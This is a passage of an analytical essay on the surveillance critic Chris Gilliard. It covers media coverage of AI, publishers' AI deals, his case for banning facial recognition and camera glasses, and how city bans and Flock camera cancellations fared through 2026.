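Older research is closer to Gilliard's account. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* covered eight months of reporting in six British outlets and found that nearly 60 percent of articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, adds that a third of the sources in that 2018 study came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The tone of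 American coverage seems to have become more critical since then, but there is less evidence that reporters have broadened their range of sources.

### Publishers' deals and product reviews

News organisations also do business with the companies they cover. On the podcast, Gilliard compared Arizona State's partnership with the deals publishers were signing with AI companies. The deals reminded him of the "pivot to video" in the mid-2010s, when many publishers laid off writers and hired video producers because Facebook was promoting video. Facebook later admitted it had overstated how long people watched. He thought it was "a very short step" from the AI deals to OpenAI bankrupting journalism.

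He chose a poor example when he named the *New York Times* among the publishers signing deals. The paper had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and was still suing them when he spoke. Hanna gave a better example, the German publisher Axel Springer, which had signed with OpenAI. Many others followed, and Lewis and colleagues mention the *Wall Street Journal* and Axios. The *Times* did license its journalism for AI in 2025, but to Amazon.

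The comparison is only partly right. The pivot to video cost publishers money because they had to make something new for an audience that was smaller than they thought, whereas an AI company pays them for articles they already have. But in both cases the publisher comes to depend on a company that also competes for its readers. A chatbot that answers questions about the news may give people less reason to visit a newspaper's site.

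A deal could also affect what a newspaper publishes. Lewis and his co-authors describe a study in which Chinese journalists, worried about their independence, sought approval before reporting critically on potential AI partners. That is worrying, but Chinese newsrooms work under pressures that American ones don't. Showing the same effect in the United States would require comparing coverage before and after a deal.

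Product reviews involve money too, since many review sites earn a commission when readers buy through their links. In *Don't Give Surveillance for Christmas* (December 2021), Gilliard and Marx discussed the ethics of technology media recommending surveillance devices. Reviewers usually judge a video doorbell for the buyer, by its picture quality, price and ease of use, so the harm Gilliard worries about most, to the people it films, doesn't lower its score.

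Activists had raised this with reviewers that March. Fight for the Future's *Joint Letter from 20+ racial justice and civil rights groups* asked CNET, Consumer Reports, Digital Trends, TechRadar, Tom's Guide and Wirecutter to stop recommending Ring cameras. The signatories were all organisations, and the letter does not name Gilliard. It cited Ring's more than 2,000 police partnerships and Los Angeles detectives who had asked Ring owners for footage of Black Lives Matter protests. It argued that a product that endangers Black people can't be the best in its category.

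One of the letter's statistics is weak. It compares the share of fatal police encounters that involved Ring's police partners with the share of the country's departments that were partners, about 7 percent. But departments range from a handful of officers to tens of thousands, so a few big-city forces could account for much of the difference. The Los Angeles requests are better evidence because they show what police did with the cameras.

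Wired, which was not among the six, later took much the same position. Its reviewer Adrienne So explained that the magazine did not recommend Ring cameras, although they were cheap and popular, because homeowners shouldn't be able to act as vigilantes. Her explanation doesn't establish that the letter or Gilliard influenced Wired, but it shows that a reviewer can count a product's effect on neighbours as a fault.

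### Do the sceptics understate AI?

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thinks the greater danger is that readers hear too little about what AI can do. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in December 2024, he divided critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second group. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the huge sums companies were investing and things AI had already done, such as reproducing the lost voice of a patient with ALS. He also described how the psychologist Gary Marcus had published questions that OpenAI's earlier models got wrong, and GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. Newton wrote that critics like Marcus were "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while the people building it raised the ceiling.

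Paris Marx replied in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that Newton's two camps were a false choice, since AI can be bad at a job and still dangerous. Others also objected to the division. Willison's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* relayed Benjamin Riley's count of at least nine kinds of sceptic, and Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* argued that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. Gilliard fits neither camp because he objects to many products whether or not they work.

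Marx complained more broadly that technology journalists are too close to the industry. Newton had admitted he regretted keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency, because much of what he wrote about was irrelevant or lost people money. Marx also argued that friendly coverage of Uber had helped the company weaken taxi regulation and workers' rights before most people noticed.

Newton has turned out to be right about the technology. Marx saw "ample reason" to believe that companies were exaggerating what AI could do, and anyone who relied on that in 2024 would have been badly unprepared for the next two years. Marx has the better argument about journalism. Crypto also had heavy investment and many users, which show only that people want a product. Gilliard's questions apply to sceptical reporting too, because a reporter who always calls the same professor for a quote about AI's failures hasn't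 checked anything either.

His complaint about Ann and Fry is also out of date in one respect. He said that "these technologies can do no such thing" as enrol in classes or choose them, which was a fair correction in early 2024. According to Arizona State University's *ChatGPT Edu*, the version of ChatGPT the university now offers can do research, work across files and apps, and complete tasks with many steps. Software like that could easily look through a course catalogue and suggest a timetable. A reporter sent to Ferris State today would have to find out what the software had done and who had told it to, rather than assume that software doesn't choose courses.

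## Why does he call for refusal and abolition instead of reform?

Gilliard often hears that it is too late to object to a technology once a company has released it, and that everyone else has to adapt. In his UVA Law interview, soon after ChatGPT appeared, he called this attitude the "Borg Complex", a term the writer L. M. Sacasas took from the *Star Trek* villains who tell their victims that resistance is futile. He saw "a kernel of truth" in it, but pointed out that the United States has a long history of banning or severely restricting things that harm people.

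He said much the same about schools. In *ChatGPT will lead colleges to increase student surveillance. Here’s how*, Gilliard and Rorabaugh (2023) imagined a classroom where one AI writes the assignment, a second does it, and a third checks whether a student did the work. They wrote that this is not inevitable, though anyone who believed the hype might think it was.

### Asbestos and mathematics

Gilliard gave his best-known answer to the *Washington Post* in 2021. Nobody looks at asbestos and says we can't outlaw chemistry, he told the paper, but people look at facial recognition and say, "You can't outlaw math." Navaroli read the answer back to him four years later.

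The argument compares facial recognition to asbestos products. Asbestos products depend on chemistry, and governments restrict them without stopping anyone from doing chemistry. Facial recognition depends on mathematics in much the same way, so a government could ban facial recognition without banning mathematics. This is a good reply to the slogan, but it only shows that a ban is possible. Gilliard still needs a separate argument that facial recognition does enough harm to deserve one.

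Asbestos is also easier to control. Somebody has to mine it, ship it and install it, whereas anyone can copy software, and free face-matching programs are already online. But a police department also needs a database of photographs, a budget, usually a contract with a supplier, and a court that will accept the results, and a law can regulate all of these. A ban is much less effective against one person with a laptop. In 2024 two Harvard students showed that they could identify strangers by running video from Meta's camera glasses through a public face search engine, and a rule about police purchases would not have stopped them.

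The history of asbestos is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, decades after doctors learned that asbestos causes cancer. A federal court threw out most of that ban in 1991, and the agency did not ban the last type that American companies still imported until 2024.

Gilliard also compares improving a harmful product, instead of banning it, to improving a restaurant that poisons its customers. He told UVA Law that nobody would be impressed by a new version of the restaurant that "now poisons 20% fewer people." The argument is convincing for a restaurant because the customers can eat somewhere else. It is less convincing for cars, which kill many people every year and which most countries have made safer without banning them. Whether to ban a technology therefore depends a lot on how much good it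 does, and Gilliard thinks facial recognition does very little.

### His case against facial recognition

Part of his case is about freedom, and it draws on Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger's writing about "obscurity", which he explains as the ability to go about your business in a free society. People should be able to worship, see a doctor or meet their friends without harassment, and without having to satisfy anybody first. Much of this depends on strangers not knowing who you are. A network of cameras with facial recognition can identify everyone who passes, including people at a protest or outside a clinic. Gilliard told UVA Law that police have often used surveillance against people exercising constitutional rights, and mentioned the surveillance of New York mosques after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

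His other reasons concern race, and he set them out in a 2018 essay for Real Life, *Friction-Free Racism*. For eight years he taught in a summer programme for Detroit schoolchildren, and every year someone from the engineering faculty told him off for using the copier and accused him of lying or demanded proof that he taught there. He imagined a future in which such people wore smart glasses that showed them who belonged in a building. They would be just as suspicious of him, but he might no longer see it. He did not enjoy the confrontations, but he learned from them how people saw him and how safe he was. He wrote that the glasses would make people "more comfortable and protected in their racism."

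In the same essay, he places facial recognition in a long history of measuring bodies to rank them. He cites the sociologist Simone Browne on Alphonse Bertillon, who introduced a system for identifying criminals by body measurements in 1883, and on the pseudoscience of reading character from the skull. New companies claim that software can detect a person's emotions or propensity for violence from their face. Gilliard answers that no measurement, "whether done by calipers or facial recognition," can establish who someone is independently of the society that classifies them.

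This argument is persuasive about software that guesses at character, but less so about a police search that compares a suspect's face with mugshots, because that search has a right answer and the software can find it. Gilliard calls such matching one of the "most mundane" uses of the technology, but it is the use that most laws and lawsuits address. His argument about freedom is a stronger objection to an accurate search.

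### Why better accuracy would not satisfy him

Facial recognition does make mistakes, and Gilliard lives near some of the people harmed by them. The first two known wrongful arrests of Black people because of a false match happened in Detroit, according to Deadline Detroit. Gilliard said that in one case, the man found out about the software only because an officer let slip that the computer must have got it wrong.

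When Boston held a hearing on banning facial recognition in 2020, campaigners warned that the technology was dangerous whether it worked or not, so better software would not have settled their objection. Others at the hearing spoke about accuracy. The police commissioner, William Gross, said his department would not use the technology unless it was "100 percent accurate", as Privacy SOS recounts. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini testified that some systems had not detected her face until she put on a white mask.

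The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, police would scan more people of colour because they put more cameras in minority neighbourhoods. Perfect accuracy would not change whom police choose to watch. Gilliard made a similar point in *Friction-Free Racism*, complaining that governments and companies had invested so heavily in these tools that critics could often ask only for better data and tighter rules, so that the tools would harm fewer innocent people.

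In an example that doesn't involve police, the owner of Madison Square Garden used facial recognition to turn lawyers away from its venues, including Radio City Music Hall, and several of them sued, according to BC Law Magazine's *Face-off Over Facial Recognition* (2024). The software had recognised the lawyers correctly, and more accurate software would only have identified more of them.

Accuracy still matters a great deal to people who could be jailed because of a software error, and Gilliard's argument is consistent with that. But a police chief who buys more accurate software has addressed only one of his objections.

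### "Should not exist"

By November 2025 Gilliard was calling himself an abolitionist. He told Navaroli that many surveillance technologies should not exist and that people should reject them in every way they can, though he knew some people found this impractical. He had already told UVA Law that some products are "best smashed into bits," and complained that policy discussions usually begin with how to make a product less harmful.

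People usually object that a product has good uses. When someone on social media told Gilliard about a use for Meta's camera glasses, he answered, "you can use your AK as a doorstop", but that is not what a rifle is for. He thinks the glasses exist mainly to normalise constant surveillance and make harassment easier.

The comparison is funny but unfair to some people who wear the glasses. Nobody needs a rifle to hold a door open, but blind people use Meta's glasses to read labels and describe their surroundings while keeping their hands free, and Meta designed the camera for this. Gilliard could reply that the harm to strangers outweighs the benefit, or that a company could make a reading aid that doesn't secretly record people, though the second reply would be a proposal for reform.

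He also offers no evidence about why Meta makes the glasses, and the company has an ordinary reason to want a product that might replace the phone. But his argument doesn't depend on Meta's motives if the glasses make it easy to film women without their knowledge, as the French investigation suggests.

Gilliard hopes that embarrassment will stop some people from wearing camera glasses, as a ban would. Navaroli recalled that people had been shamed out of wearing Google Glass, an earlier pair, and Gilliard said, "we can again". That may be harder with Meta's glasses because they look like ordinary Ray-Bans, while Google Glass looked odd enough for everyone in a bar to notice.

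### Refusing ChatGPT, and who can refuse

Gilliard has never used ChatGPT, and he told Navaroli that he never would and that he wouldn't recognise it on a screen. He also agreed with *ChatGPT Should Not Exist*, an essay that his late friend and co-author David Golumbia wrote shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Golumbia got a lot of criticism for it, but Gilliard thinks "it's turned out to be the right call."

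His main reason comes from teaching. He told UVA Law that people find out what they think by writing, alone or with others, and that he did not want to hand that over to "a super complex autocomplete." Someone had asked ChatGPT to grade the essay he wrote with Rorabaugh, and it gave the essay a B-minus and recommended a five-paragraph theme, the rigid format that American schools teach beginners. He also connects refusal with Black history. He told Navaroli that within recent memory it was illegal to teach Black people to read, and that a few very rich men are now offering a machine so that nobody has to read.

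A critic who has not used ChatGPT since 2022 has to rely on other people to know what it can do. "Autocomplete" is a poor description of today's AI tutors, and a chatbot can help someone learn to read. But Gilliard can object to a chatbot's effects without using it, just as he can object to a doorbell camera he doesn't own. His worry about students who stop writing doesn't depend on the software being bad, and the problem might be worse if the software is good.

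He also practises refusal on a small scale. When somebody, probably a child, threw eggs at his car, a neighbour offered to send footage from his Ring doorbell to the police. Gilliard declined and cleaned the car with white vinegar and a paper towel. Many of his neighbours are Arab or Muslim, and he thought that calling the police could do a child far more harm than the eggs had done to the car.

Many people can't refuse surveillance technology. During the pandemic, colleges used remote exam software that made students show their faces and scan their rooms, and students who objected had little chance of taking the exam another way. Workers whose employer hands out camera glasses are in a similar position. Gilliard's own refusals, such as keeping his face off camera, may encourage others, but a warehouse worker who follows his example can still be fired. Because personal refusal doesn't protect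 her, she needs a union, a law or an employer that decides against the glasses.

### What he would accept

Gilliard is less absolute than the word "abolition" suggests. He told Navaroli that it would be "nice" to have a fitness device whose data did not go to a company and from there to an authoritarian government. He told UVA Law that people who feel they must have cameras at home should go ahead, as long as the footage stays on a server in the basement and neither Amazon nor the police are involved. He does not oppose tracking diseases. He and Golumbia ended their 2021 essay for Real Life by asking for a "much richer set of measures" to regulate surveillance technology.

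These are reforms, because they keep the device and change who controls the data. They are also hard to reconcile with some of his other views, since a camera that stores its footage on a server in the basement still films everyone who walks past. His position makes most sense if he sorts technologies by whether a harmless version could exist. A step counter could store its records only on the device. Facial recognition in public places cannot work without scanning everyone, so he sees no way to reform it.

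He is also pessimistic about rules for powerful institutions. "Surveillance always finds its level," he told UVA Law, and he called it "pure fantasy" to think that ordinary people could turn these systems to their advantage. His example was police body cameras, which reformers wanted to hold officers to account. He accepted that the footage had sometimes helped people get justice, but said police had found many ways around the cameras.

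He overreaches when he adds that if surveillance worked, Britain, with all its cameras, would be the safest place in the world. Cameras could prevent some thefts in a car park without making Britain the safest country.

### The case for regulated use

Facial recognition has helped police. In 2018 a gunman killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland and refused to cooperate after his arrest. Officers identified him by searching a state database of photographs. They would probably have learned his name soon anyway, but the same search could matter much more when a suspect is still free or an injured person can't speak.

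The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes bans and argues that the best systems are almost equally accurate across racial groups. On this view, the government should set standards and keep police from using bad software. Asress Gikay, a law scholar at Brunel University London, wants Britain to regulate live facial recognition step by step instead of banning it, because it can help police find serious offenders.

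Phil Ting, a California legislator, wrote the state's temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras. After it expired, he proposed regulation instead, which would have let police use the technology as long as a match was not their only reason for an arrest or a search. His change of approach reflects the risk that if a ban fails or runs out, police may have no limits at all.

Detroit has tried something similar. In 2024, when the city settled a lawsuit over one of the wrongful arrests, its police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone. This should prevent some of the worst mistakes, but it doesn't protect obscurity, because officers could follow the rule and still identify everyone at a demonstration. A stricter law that required a warrant for each search and banned live scanning of crowds would meet much of Gilliard's objection. He and the reformers would then disagree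 mainly about whether police would obey it.

### What bans and refusals have achieved

In July 2020 Gilliard spoke on a panel about banning facial recognition. WGBH's *The Fight to Ban Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) lists the panel's questions, including whether the technology was already too widespread to ban. Another speaker, Ben Ewen-Campen, had led the campaign that in June 2019 made Somerville, Massachusetts, the first East Coast city to ban use of the technology.

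Several city bans have lasted. Ban the Scan's campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, lists Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis. How well a ban works depends on its wording. *Washington Post* reporters found in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked other agencies to run searches that they could not run themselves. Boston's ban already covered scans that officials obtain through third parties (Comeau 2020, *Boston Becomes Latest City to Ban Facial Recognition*).

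Other bans have weakened or lapsed. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 let police use it again to investigate violent crimes. California's legislators softened Ting's bill before passing it, as Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition at music festivals targeted, California police ban softens*, and the three-year ban expired at the start of 2023.

The bans also did not spread as some people expected. Biometric Update's *AI policy advisor says facial recognition bans could spread to states* reported a 2019 forecast by Mutale Nkonde, a Harvard fellow, that they would soon reach the states and then the federal government. Seven years later, Congress still has not passed one. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from that September that would stop federal agencies from acquiring the technology and use grants to pressure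 states. The American Civil Liberties Union had filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests that year, in Maryland and Florida.

Campaigners are still winning locally. Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, although criminal cases involving its past use remain in the courts, as Blake (2026) found in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*. The anti-surveillance group S.T.O.P. says New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani has endorsed a council bill to ban the technology in places open to the public.

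Meanwhile, facial recognition has spread elsewhere. ABC News' *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* (2026) reported in June that Kansas City, Missouri, plans to put facial recognition cameras on its buses. *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026) reports that English councils are using the technology more and have asked for more regulation. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020, but added it to Ring doorbells in December 2025.

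Public anger has sometimes moved companies faster than laws have. In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, which searches footage from neighbours' cameras for a lost dog. Many viewers saw that the same network could search for a person. Within days, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers to police, but it kept Search Party. In July Flock also withdrew "distress detection", which was meant to pick up distressed voices through its street microphones.

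Cities have gone further and removed Flock's cameras. The cameras read licence plates rather than faces, but they raise the same question of whether a community can get rid of surveillance it has already installed. Police in Westland, a Detroit suburb, decided not to renew their contract (Braddock, 2026, *Westland police dropping Flock Safety camera contract amid privacy concerns*). In August the council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 to stop using the readers (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to end its contract and turn off the cameras. Several members had changed their minds at about the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*). In December the council president in Columbus,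 Ohio, announced the city would let its contract expire on Christmas Day. *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (Focal News, 2026) gave broken public trust as a reason.

No evidence connects Gilliard with any of these decisions. The decisions do support his reply to the inevitability claim, because the cities stopped using cameras that were already installed. They are weaker support for abolition, because councils objected to misuse and the risk to immigrants, and a city that lets one contract lapse can sign another. Albany, California, came closest to Gilliard's position. Aleksey (2026) reported in *Flock is out* that its council also turned down the option of replacing Flock with a smaller number of Motorola cameras.
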